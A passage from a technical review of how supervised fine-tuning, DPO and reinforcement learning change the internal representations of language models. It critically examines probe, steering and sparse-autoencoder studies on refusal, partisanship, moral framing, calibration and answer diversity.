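In the 7B version, the difference-of-means direction from harmless to harmful prompts turns sharply between the base model and the SFT snapshot, then changes little through DPO and the final model. This fits the much larger weight changes that Qi and colleagues found during SFT. The change in direction is not evidence that the two categories became harder to tell apart.

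The same pattern holds for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations. Their directions remain distinct from one another through the final model, although SFT moves the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the direction for harm in general.

The seven directions could converge without the merging of categories that the argument from similar replies predicts. Each direction runs from harmless prompts to one kind of harm. If post-training moves all harmful prompts further from harmless ones by the same amount, the directions become more alike, but the distances between the seven kinds of harm stay the same. A probe trained to tell hate speech from violations of privacy would show whether those categories had merged.

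The Olmo snapshots also show that a probe can score high before the network has learned anything. When the harmful prompts come from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, the directions reach a high AUC even in the first snapshot, when the weights are still random. A network with random weights gives different hidden states to different tokens, so a probe can pick up the words that are typical of each collection.

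Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary lowers the AUC for some kinds of harm to between 0.6 and 0.8 in early snapshots, but for violence and privacy the AUC stays near its maximum from the start. The random network scores close to chance only when the harmless prompts are copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced and the sentence structure kept.

If a probe scores almost as well on an untrained network, an AUC that stays high from the base model through SFT and DPO is weak evidence that post-training preserved the category. Running the same probe on random weights takes little compute and gives the lower bound that Belinkov recommends.

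### SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no human preferences, but it can show what reinforcement learning does to categories unrelated to its reward. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained four chat models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on mathematics or programming. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reference solutions, SFT with a penalty for divergence from the starting model, or RLVR.

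The models had already been through post-training, so the experiment tests whether later training damages distinctions that earlier post-training helped to shape, not whether preference training damages a base model's distinctions.

Elcock and colleagues tracked seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy, power-seeking and stereotypes. For each, they took pairs of opposite examples, such as a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic continuation, and recorded the hidden states at the last input token. They then divided the distance between the two class averages after training by the distance before training. A ratio below 1 means the averages moved closer together.

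SFT compressed several of the concepts. Refusal and power-seeking changed markedly, while stereotypes and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems stayed comparatively stable. RLVR left the distances largely unchanged. SFT also affected behaviour more than RLVR did. Across a broad set of tests of safety, factual accuracy, bias and other qualities, SFT changed scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points and RLVR by 1.5. SFT improved scores about as often as it lowered them.

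The refusal result is especially relevant because it comes from the point where the model is about to begin its answer, which is where blurring should occur if the argument from similar replies is right. But this possible blurring came from SFT on mathematics and programming, with no preference data.

However, the distance ratio can't show that the categories blurred, because it doesn't measure the scatter within each class. The ratio for refusal was 0.87 in Qwen2.5 3B after training on mathematics with a weak divergence penalty. If the scatter stayed the same, a probe that was 97.7% accurate before training would be 95.9% accurate afterwards. If the scatter also shrank by 13%, the probe's accuracy wouldn't change.

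The compression also tracked behaviour, which gives Elcock and colleagues another reason to take it seriously. Across models and snapshots, changes in distance correlated with changes in test scores for all seven concepts, at between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a smaller distance didn't always mean worse behaviour. Many of the data points are successive snapshots of the same run, and any two measures that drift steadily during training will correlate, so the figures probably overstate how closely distance and behaviour are linked.

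### What the divergence penalty does

The penalised version of SFT adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = SFT loss + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the chat model before the new training, and the divergence compares its next-token probabilities with those of the model being trained. As β rose, the model's behaviour moved back towards its starting point. In the two models Elcock and colleagues tested, the average change in test scores fell from 4.7 points with no penalty to 4.3 at a β of 0.05, 3.8 at 0.1 and 2.3 at 0.5. The refusal ratio in Qwen2.5 3B recovered from 0.87 at the weakest penalty to 0.92 at higher ones.

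The penalty's partial success supports the theoretical argument that keeping a model's outputs close to the starting model's also protects the internal distinctions behind them. Refusal is a favourable case, though, because it shows up directly in what the model writes. The penalty can also undo beneficial changes, because it doesn't distinguish them from damage.

The penalty is probably not the main reason RLVR changed the models so little. The RLVR runs used a coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of the smallest that Elcock and colleagues tried with SFT. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because they apply to losses of different sizes, but even with the strongest penalty, SFT caused more drift than RLVR.

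A simpler explanation is that the SFT runs involved more training. On mathematics, SFT had four times the peak learning rate, which scales the size of each update, and used 351 updates compared with 150 for RLVR. On programming, it had twice the learning rate and used 420 updates compared with 200. Elcock and colleagues matched the amount of data but not how much training changed the model, and they ran each combination once.

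The way RLVR chooses what to reinforce could also make it gentler. SFT trains a model on solutions that someone else wrote, and the push on each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The push is therefore strongest on tokens the model would almost never have chosen. RLVR works with answers that the model writes itself. The version in this study, called GRPO, samples 16 answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage:

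advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages depend on how many of the 16 answers are right:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
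| 1 | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.3 | −3.9 |
| 0 or 16 | No push from the reward | No push from the reward |

The reward therefore changes the model only on problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only by shifting probability among answers it already gives. The model does not have to adopt another author's style. If this is why RLVR preserves categories, reinforcement learning on human preferences might preserve them too, because it also works with the model's own answers. But a preference reward model scores the tone and style of every answer, so it could change far more of the model's behaviour than a check on the final result does.

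### Six preference methods compared

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared DPO with the reinforcement learning algorithms developers use for RLHF, which none of the experiments described so far did. They used six methods to further train each of three small chat models (SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) on versions of the UltraFeedback preference data. To save computation, they trained only small add-on matrices in the attention layers.

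They trained a linear probe to identify the preferred answer in a pair. Its input was the hidden state at the last token of one answer minus that of the other, and it predicted whether the preferred answer came first in the subtraction. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the subtraction cancels anything their hidden states share. The last column of the table below gives the change in average score on MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades answers out of 10.

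| Method | How it learns from preferences | Separability of preferred and rejected answers | Change in MT-Bench (SmolLM, Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforces highly rewarded answers | About the same | +0.10, −0.10, +0.02 |
| GRPO | Rewards answers relative to others in a group | Higher | −0.15, +0.03, 0.00 |
| KTO | Uses single answers labelled good or bad | Highest | −0.14, −0.02, −0.07 |
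| SimPO | Uses pairs, with no reference model | About the same | −0.25, +0.29, −0.02 |
| DPO | Uses pairs, with a reference model | Lower in Llama and Qwen | −0.14, +0.12, +0.04 |
| ORPO | Adds a preference penalty to SFT | Lower in Llama and Qwen | −0.14, −4.21, −1.94 |

ORPO badly damaged the answers of Llama and Qwen, so a loss of separability there could be one symptom of a generally broken model. DPO kept the quality of their answers about the same or slightly improved it, but still made preferred answers harder to tell from rejected ones. This is what one would expect if preference training could blur a category without making the output worse. It is also surprising, because DPO trains models on the distinction between preferred and rejected answers.

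Even with DPO, the loss didn't appear in SmolLM3. It also contrasts with Galatolo and Beloucif's comparison of released models, where probes for preferred answers scored about the same before and after preference training. But Sinha and colleagues started from models that developers had already tuned and applied a second round of preference training, so their result may reflect repeated training more than the first exposure.

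Sinha and colleagues look for an explanation using crosscoders, networks that learn one shared dictionary of features for two models and show how each feature differs between them. They attribute the decline after DPO to features that rotated, and the decline after ORPO to features that weakened. Rotation alone can't explain the decline after DPO, because a refitted probe adjusts to it. The crosscoder results would also need to show that the features rotated towards one another or into dimensions where the hidden states already scatter widely, since only then would separability fall.

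They also suggest that methods which directly optimise the difference in probability between two answers harm the distinction, while methods that improve the model step by step, as PPO does, preserve it. SimPO, which they count among the PPO-style methods, is a counterexample because it learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO but left separability about the same. They attribute KTO's success to the fact that it penalises bad answers more strongly than it rewards good ones. Retraining KTO with equal weights would be a simple way to test this.

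The results for PPO are mildly reassuring about reinforcement learning, but PPO also had little effect on quality. It changed MT-Bench scores by at most 0.10, which is too small to tell from chance with 80 graded turns per model. PPO might preserve categories better than DPO, or these runs might have changed the models less. GRPO also had almost no effect on the scores of Llama and Qwen, but it raised separability, so a method can evidently alter hidden states without much effect on measured quality.

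An answer can be preferred because it is correct, polite, complete or just well laid out, so preferred and rejected answers don't form a semantic category like truth or harm. If a probe distinguishes them less accurately after DPO, it may have stopped detecting one of these qualities while still detecting the others, and a single score can't show which.

Toxicity is a clearer semantic category. Sinha and colleagues mention earlier work in which DPO made toxic features harder to read with a linear probe in the early layers and shifted them to later ones. Such a shift is less likely to explain the decline that Sinha and colleagues found for DPO, because they trained probes at every layer.

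### Reinforcement learning against a preference reward model

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training* (2026) makes the strongest claim of damage, reporting that effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 over successive training stages. These values must be normalised, because effective rank in its usual form can't be less than 1. None of the stages compared is preference training, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. A fall in effective rank also doesn't establish that any category became harder to read, and in Tülu 3.1 effective rank rose during DPO. The result may be a good reason to worry about long chains of fine-tuning, but it can't support a claim about RLHF.

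Most of this evidence does not involve RLHF in the strict sense, which is reinforcement learning against a learned preference reward. Wang and colleagues used DPO, Elcock and colleagues used checkable rewards, and Olmo 3's post-training has no stage of reinforcement learning on preferences alone. The PPO runs by Sinha and colleagues come closest, but their probes tested which answer was preferred. None of these experiments measures whether strict RLHF makes truth, harmfulness or emotion harder to read.

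Such an experiment could start SFT, DPO and PPO runs from the same snapshot and test them with the same probes. Researchers should compare the runs at equal KL divergence from the snapshot, not at equal step counts. Otherwise the method that changed the model least will look safest, which may explain DPO's good results against SFT, and RLVR's good results too. If PPO blurred a category more than SFT did at the same divergence, the preference reward would be a plausible cause. If the methods did equal harm, the amount of training would matter more than the method.

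## Whether the model still uses distinctions it still encodes

Preference training might stop a category such as political camp from affecting the model's answers, while leaving it as easy for a probe to detect as before. Training could also give a category an influence on answers that it lacked in the base model.

### From reading a category to testing its influence

Suppose a model has to answer "Yes" or "No". Leaving aside a rescaling step, the gap between the two words' scores is the top-layer hidden state multiplied by a fixed list of weights, u. If a category moves the hidden state by Δh, the gap changes by

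u · Δh = |u| |Δh| cos θ

where the bars denote lengths and θ is the angle between u and Δh. If the angle is 90 degrees, the category has no effect on the choice, however far it moves the hidden state and however well a probe detects it. At a lower layer, a category can affect the answer only if some later layer responds to it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns that this may never happen.

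*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues tested whether a category's direction influences a model. They found the direction with a probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Steering adds a direction instead. Du and colleagues changed models' verdicts by adding truth directions.

If pushing the model's activations along a direction changes the output, that direction can influence the output. A result with no change is harder to interpret, because the push may have been too weak, at the wrong layer, or along only part of what represents the category.

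Causes other than preference training can also lead a model to encode a distinction without using it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced encoding and use in two model families and found that the parts of the network that encode a concept did not overlap with the parts that generate text about it. A gap between encoding and use in a chat model is therefore evidence about preference training only if the gap is smaller in the base model.

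Sparse autoencoders allow the same tests on units smaller than a whole category, namely the individual directions in their dictionaries, which are called features.

### Partisanship in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell whether a Republican or a Democrat had written a tweet, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.935 on held-out tweets, and the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a probe like this would label about 83% of tweets correctly. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Training on labelled tweets gave the probe an advantage, but the model evidently encodes more about party than is apparent from its answers.

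In *The Neutral Mask*, the study behind the Heritage Foundation and ACLU examples, Tam used this probe to compare the base and Instruct models on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday subjects. For each sentence, Tam took the hidden state at layer 18 and computed its score along the partisan direction, with positive scores on the Republican side.

| Scores over 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
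|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range shrinks more than fourfold and the standard deviation more than threefold. The prompts about the Heritage Foundation, the ACLU and abortion access account for about 44% of the base model's variance. Without them, its standard deviation would still be about 0.18, so the narrowing doesn't depend on them.

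Tam describes this as compression of the partisan signal, which could easily be taken to mean that the model distinguishes the camps less well. The scores can't show that, because they measure the spread over all prompts and not the gap between camps relative to the scatter within them. Suppose half the prompts were conservative and half progressive. Very different arrangements would give the same standard deviations:

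| Model | Overall standard deviation | Gap between camps | Scatter within each camp | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.235 | 0.40 | 0.123 | 95% |
| Instruct, everything shrinks equally | 0.070 | 0.12 | 0.037 | 95% |
| Instruct, mostly the gap shrinks | 0.070 | 0.04 | 0.067 | 62% |
| Instruct, mostly the scatter shrinks | 0.070 | 0.13 | 0.026 | 99% |

The tweets can be separated well even though their scores fall in a narrow range. In the Instruct model, the average Republican and Democratic tweets score only 0.166 apart, but scores vary little enough around those averages for the probe to do well. Tam never trained a probe on the base model, so there is no matching figure for it.

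Using the Instruct model's probe on the base model may also exaggerate the narrowing. Logistic regression chooses weights that cancel out unrelated variation in the model it is trained on. This cancellation seems to matter a lot here, since the plain difference between the parties' averages gave an AUC of only 0.715. If unrelated variation doesn't cancel in the same way in the base model, the base model's scores will spread out more even if it represents partisanship no more strongly.

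The choice of token alone could also make the Instruct scores more alike. Tam does not specify which token the prompt scores come from, or whether the Instruct model received its prompts in a chat template. The model's replies read like answers to a user, which suggests it did. If so, and if the scores come from the last token, every Instruct score might come from the same end-of-message marker, while the base scores come from different words.

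### Inactive features and the claim of a cut link

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into features, and identified five with recognisable political content by reading the tweets that activated each one most. One responded to rhetoric against the Biden administration, and another to progressive advocacy. These five features were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the Instruct model.

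This result may not mean that post-training switched off political content. The autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each hidden state and sets the other 32,704 to zero, so a feature that dropped from 60th place to 70th would appear to vanish even if it had weakened only slightly.

The features also have the same index numbers as in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where the dictionary came from the Instruct model's own hidden states, so they are evidently active in that model when it reads partisan tweets. Tam found that they are inactive in it on these 84 prompts. They were rarely active on these prompts in the base model either. The anti-Biden feature responded to the Heritage Foundation prompt, and another feature responded to six prompts, including ones about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

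The feature analysis more convincingly explains the Instruct model's average score of 0.169. That score is more Republican than the average Republican tweet's, although the model's replies are neutral. About two thirds of it is a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the contribution from individual features comes from one that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. A score along a "partisan" direction can therefore reflect a chat model's style.

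To test the features' influence on the output, Tam added individual features to the hidden states of both models while they continued 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model described what the programmes are designed to do. Adding the progressive feature made the base model argue for the programmes, but the Instruct model again gave a neutral description.

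Tam concludes that post-training cut the causal link between partisan structure and output. Tam also argues that the Instruct model's internal representation still responds, partly because each push changed the partisan score equally in both models. But each push adds a fixed vector, which changes the score by the same amount in any model, so the equal change follows from arithmetic and doesn't support this claim.

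The main evidence against a complete break between the model's partisan representation and its output comes from Tam's own earlier study, *The Amplifying Mirror*. Pushing the Instruct model along the full partisan direction changed its output on a set of 150 prompts. Asked to continue "Medicare for All would", it praised comprehensive coverage after a push to the left and wrote of "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. *The Neutral Mask* cites this result as a sign that neutrality is fragile, but the result is also a sign that the representation and the output are still linked.

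The studies may differ because of the strength of the steering. In *The Neutral Mask*, the strongest steering along the full direction moved the partisan score by 12.00, while the same amount of steering with the anti-Biden or progressive feature moved it by 1.46 and 1.28, respectively. The published examples of steered text cover only the individual features.

The prompt format may matter too. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the Instruct model continues the prompt from mid-sentence, as a base model would. In *The Neutral Mask*, it replies as an assistant. If the format explains the conflict, partisanship still affects the model's text in general but has much less effect when the model answers a user. Running both tests with both formats would show whether this is the case.

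Another weakness is that Tam picked features by how much they helped a probe predict party. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth and found that the features best aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones the model uses. The Instruct model could likewise respond to partisan features that Tam did not test.

Evidence from other chat models also counts against a general disconnect between the distinctions models encode and the ones they use. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) examined seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages and shifted their political leaning by changing the output of selected attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens.

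Tam's results support the narrower conclusion that the Instruct model encodes party well but usually doesn't write in a partisan voice, and that at least two political features affect its text less than they affect the base model's. This resembles Wang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO mostly keeps the existing structure and changes how the model uses it.

### Moral framing, where training adds a link

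Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a change in the opposite direction in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each. They asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B whether the actions were justified, and measured the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No".

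| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for framing, at the best layer | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Change in Yes–No gap, condemning to sympathetic | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and Yes–No directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

In the tuned model, the gap rose from about −12 for condemning accounts to about 0 for sympathetic ones, so the typical answer went from an almost certain "No" to a roughly even chance of "Yes" or "No". In the base model, framing changed the odds of "Yes" by only about 4%, although a probe could easily detect the framing.

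The cosine in the last row is cos θ from the equation above. It rises from 0.04 in the base model to 0.31 after tuning. In the tuned model, the cosine between framing and pairs of unrelated words, such as "cat" and "dog", never rose above about 0.05. The base model's 0.04 is therefore about what we would expect if there were no link, and 0.31 is well above it. This comparison is more useful than the 8.4-fold increase, because a ratio is hard to interpret when the smaller number is so close to zero.

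Interventions confirm that the tuned model uses framing. Konrad and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that most moved the hidden state towards "Yes" for sympathetic accounts, and replaced their outputs with averages over all the dilemmas. The effect of framing fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads left the effect almost unchanged.

The base model's result is less certain because the model may not have been answering the question. Judging by the published margin of error, its Yes–No gap typically changed by only about 0.6 between the two accounts of a dilemma, while the tuned model's changed by more than ten, so the base model hardly responded to any difference between the accounts. Giving it worked examples, as Du and colleagues did to get verdicts from their base model, would test whether it is unaffected by framing or doesn't treat the prompt as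 a request for a judgement.

The comparison also rests on one pair of models, because Konrad and colleagues had a base version for only one of the ten instruction-tuned models they tested. Framing affected verdicts in all ten, which came from three families. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine peaked at 0.25 but the effect on the gap was only 3.60, so alignment with the output is a poor guide to how much a category matters.

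A failed steering test is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a distinction it encodes, as an earlier project on the same subject, *Shingeki no Features*, illustrates. Steering Gemma 3 4B along the average difference between sympathetic and condemning accounts recovered less than 5% of the difference in its judgements. In *Decoded but Unused*, copying the whole hidden state at layer 20 from one account to the other recovered 52% or 89%, depending on the direction of copying. The copied state includes every difference between the accounts, not just framing, but the failure of simple steering didn't mean that framing was unused. The same caution applies to Tam's two features.

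Other work on morality suggests that the effect of tuning depends on the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on pairs of moral texts and added up the effects of all their attention heads. The total fell by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B, but rose by 20% in Qwen2.5 14B. Each head's share of the total changed little, so tuning seems to have strengthened or weakened the existing mechanism without replacing it.

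None of this evidence isolates the effect of preference training. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 models and separated the training stages. It found that the directions models use to apply ethical systems such as utilitarianism can already be recovered from base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshaped these directions, but later preference training did not. If moral framing follows the same pattern, RLHF may have had little to do with the new link in Gemma.

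### Old features in new contexts

A model can also activate the same features on different texts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this with dictionaries trained on base models. They selected the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens in ordinary text for which the base and chat models' hidden states differed most. On these tokens, the base dictionary still captured much of what was new in the chat model's hidden states, but only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

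On a typical prompt, Tam's base and Instruct models each had 64 active features and shared 18 of them, which is 16% of the features active in either model. Galichin and colleagues found similar overlaps on general text, though only on tokens chosen for their differences. A large turnover of features is therefore not specific to politics, so it is weak evidence that post-training targeted partisan content.

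Their case study was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the base model and the 64 that did so in the chat model, and only five were the same. Adding a combination of the chat model's features made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5% for a combination of the base model's features. They conclude that the chat model refuses by using existing features in new contexts. Some of the difference may come from the choice of token, because they recorded the base model's hidden states at a line break and the chat model's at the end of its template.

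The idea that preference training redirects a model without removing what it learned comes from work on toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but every set of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

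Lee and colleagues explained how such small changes could have this effect. When the hidden state matches a neuron's stored pattern, the neuron adds a fixed vector to that state, which makes certain words more likely. Some of these vectors promoted insults. DPO left the patterns and vectors in place but slightly changed many weights in earlier layers. Together, these changes shifted the hidden states away from the patterns, so the neurons became less active.

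*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that changes in the activity of toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. In several models, setting these neurons' activity to its level after DPO, with everything else unchanged, produced between 2.5% and 24% of the full reduction.

Neither result measures how easily toxic and harmless text can be told apart by their hidden states. The weights that produce insults can remain even if those hidden states become more similar. If DPO shifts all hidden states by roughly the same amount, as Lee and colleagues' account suggests, the two kinds of text should stay as easy to tell apart as before. Their toxicity probe was 94% accurate on the original model, and they could have tested this by retraining it on the model after DPO.

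### When disconnection looks like degradation

A category that the model encodes but no longer uses can score worse on a probe in late layers, even if it is intact in earlier ones. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information persists by default, but the additions also bring in unrelated variation. Suppose that at a middle layer the gap between two classes is 2 and the scatter within each is 1, which allows 84% accuracy. If later layers use the category, they might double both the gap and the scatter, leaving accuracy the same. If training stops them from using it, the scatter still doubles but the gap stays at 2, and accuracy falls to 69%. Training would then seem to have blurred the category if we probed only the late layer, even though accuracy at the middle layer had not changed.

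The same can happen when researchers probe the model's own replies. A base model that continues a prompt in a partisan voice adds partisan words to its own input, while a chat model that replies neutrally does not. A probe on the reply would then do worse on the chat model even if both models represented the prompt equally well. This could also explain some of the losses that *Represented but misread* found at the position where the answer begins.

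A new link between a distinction and the model's output can cause the opposite error, making the distinction seem more sharply encoded than it is. Konrad and colleagues probed for framing at the last token, where the tuned model is about to give its verdict. The tuned model gives sympathetic accounts more favourable verdicts, so a probe can partly detect framing by detecting the verdict. The rise in accuracy from 92.0% to 96.5% may therefore reflect the tuned model's use of framing rather than a clearer representation of it.

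Probing both models on the same text, at the tokens that express the category, avoids most of these errors. For partisanship, separate probes would be trained on the base and Instruct models at the words of the tweets, before either model begins a reply. If the two probes did equally well there and only the Instruct model's probe got worse at tokens closer to the reply, the Instruct model would still encode partisanship at the tweet's words but lose some of that information in passing it to later tokens.

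## Polished answers and faithful representations: whether one costs the other

Preference training can make a model less accurate, less well calibrated and less varied in its answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the losses in accuracy, reasoning and calibration as widely observed. Researchers measure all these effects from the model's output, so the cause could be a loss in the hidden states or only a change in how the model turns hidden states into answers.

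### Accuracy: the alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of other abilities during preference training the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reported small losses on standard language tasks for InstructGPT in 2022. In 2024, Lin and colleagues measured how task performance traded off against reward. They got the best results by averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF, according to Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*

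More recent measurements show that the alignment tax depends heavily on the training data. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, applied DPO to two chat models, using pairs of answers that people had compared for harmlessness. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, science, programming and mathematics. They also measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability.

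| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, preference accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.86 | 45.25 | 81.52 |
| All pairs | 71.44 | 53.92 | 80.03 |
| Random 5% of pairs | 75.78 | 52.25 | 80.82 |
| Selected 5% of pairs | 75.93 | 56.07 | 81.39 |

Training Llama on a random twentieth of the pairs gave four fifths of the gain in preference accuracy and one fifth of the drop in benchmark scores, compared with training on all of them. Training on carefully selected pairs gave a larger gain than using the full set and lowered benchmark scores by less than a point.

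The selection method avoids pairs in which the starting model already strongly favours one answer, pairs with answers of very different lengths, and pairs whose vocabulary resembles the benchmarks. To test the idea behind the first rule, Kim and colleagues scored each pair by how strongly the starting model favoured one answer, giving more weight to cases where it already favoured the preferred one. They split the data into five groups by score and trained a separate copy of Llama on each. Training on the highest-scoring group lowered benchmark results by 3.48 points and raised preference accuracy by 1.75, while training on the lowest-scoring group lowered benchmark results by only 0.08 points and raised preference accuracy by 3.33.

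Learning people's preferences therefore doesn't lower benchmark scores by a fixed amount, since the data that taught the model least did the most damage. But both models had already been through post-training, so these figures measure the effect of a further round. A lower benchmark score could also mean either that the model lost knowledge or that it became worse at following instructions about how to answer.

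### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In a well-known example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training and much less so afterwards.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compared base and chat models on questions where the text determines how likely each option is. The chat models put too much probability on one option. Their entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread, was 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits lower than the base models' on three datasets. It fell to 47%, 42% and 55% of the correct value. For two equally likely options, the correct entropy is 1 bit, and 47% of that means the probability is split about 90 to 10.

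Young notes that Hu and colleagues extended the idea of an alignment tax to calibration in 2025. But a model can lose calibration without losing information. Suppose a model is 60% confident in one group of answers and 80% confident in another, and both figures are accurate. If training multiplies the odds it assigns to every answer by six, its confidence rises to 90% and 96%. The model is now badly overconfident, but it still ranks the more reliable answers above the less reliable ones. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones is unchanged, and dividing the odds by six would restore the calibration.

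### Diversity of answers

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured diversity by asking models the same question ten times and grouping answers with similar wording. The table shows the share of 200 questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO, then RLVR) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
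| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | Not tested | 28.5% |

Liu attributes the narrowing in Zephyr to DPO and not SFT. By this measure the evidence is thin, because the rise after DPO is from three questions to eight. The entropy of Zephyr's next-token probabilities gives clearer support. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats during SFT, then to 0.776 during DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the total fall. (A nat is a unit of entropy, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

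In the models that Qi and colleagues compared, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights much more than the preference or reward training that followed. The stage that most narrows a model's answers may therefore change its internals less than another stage does.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the benchmark's 790 questions when Liu compared wording, and for 79% when a separate model compared meaning. Longer answers may also be more varied, but the paper's figures conflict. In a test on 50 questions, the share with all ten answers in one group fell from 32% to 8% as the length limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, yet the abstract gives 33.5% at 200 tokens.

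When all ten answers to a question are the same, comparing them can't show whether the model is likely to be wrong. On those questions, the entropy of the next-token probabilities still predicted errors, though weakly (AUC 0.603). So the model's internal uncertainty can differ between questions even when its answers to each one are identical.

### Simulated populations

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024; NAACL 2025) makes a stronger claim about diversity. It tests whether language models can imitate populations of people who understand concepts differently.

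They created simulated people in two ways. One was to raise the temperature, which spreads the next-token probabilities more evenly and so makes repeated answers vary more. The other was to put a different text before each question, either a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation or, as a control, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a scrambled one.

In the first task, each of 150 simulated people twice chose a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". One person's two answers for a word should differ about as much as answers from two different people if everyone has the same idea of its colour, and less if people have different ideas. The diversity score measures how much closer together one person's answers are than different people's answers. Real people scored 15.82.

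In the other task, simulated people judged similarity, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the population had more than one concept of each word. Among real people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

Murthy and colleagues compared five "aligned" models, which had preference training, with five others, most of which had only instruction tuning. The aligned models were generally less diverse, with the Gemma models as the main exceptions. On average, their colour scores were lower by 0.495, about 3% of the human score, and their probability of having more than one concept was lower by 0.079. No model matched people on colours, and only a few did on similarity, none of them aligned.

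The study provides little evidence about RLHF in the strict sense. Four of the five aligned models learned from AI judgements. The fifth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human preferences with PPO, but the base model paired with it gave so many invalid answers that the researchers excluded that base model from both tasks. In each of the two pairs that included a Zephyr model, the two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, so differences in their SFT data could explain part of the gap.

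Murthy and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of diversity in the models' conceptual representations, but they inferred this from the models' answers and did not examine hidden states. In the temperature experiments, every simulated person received the same prompt, so the hidden states at the end of the prompt were identical and the answers differed only because of random sampling. Lower diversity in these experiments can't mean that different people's representations merged, because all the simulated people already shared one representation.

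Personas give each simulated person different hidden states. A probe could test whether those states still reveal the person's age or occupation after preference training. The diversity score can't show this, especially since unrelated and scrambled sentences increased it more than personas did.

### Narrowing of style

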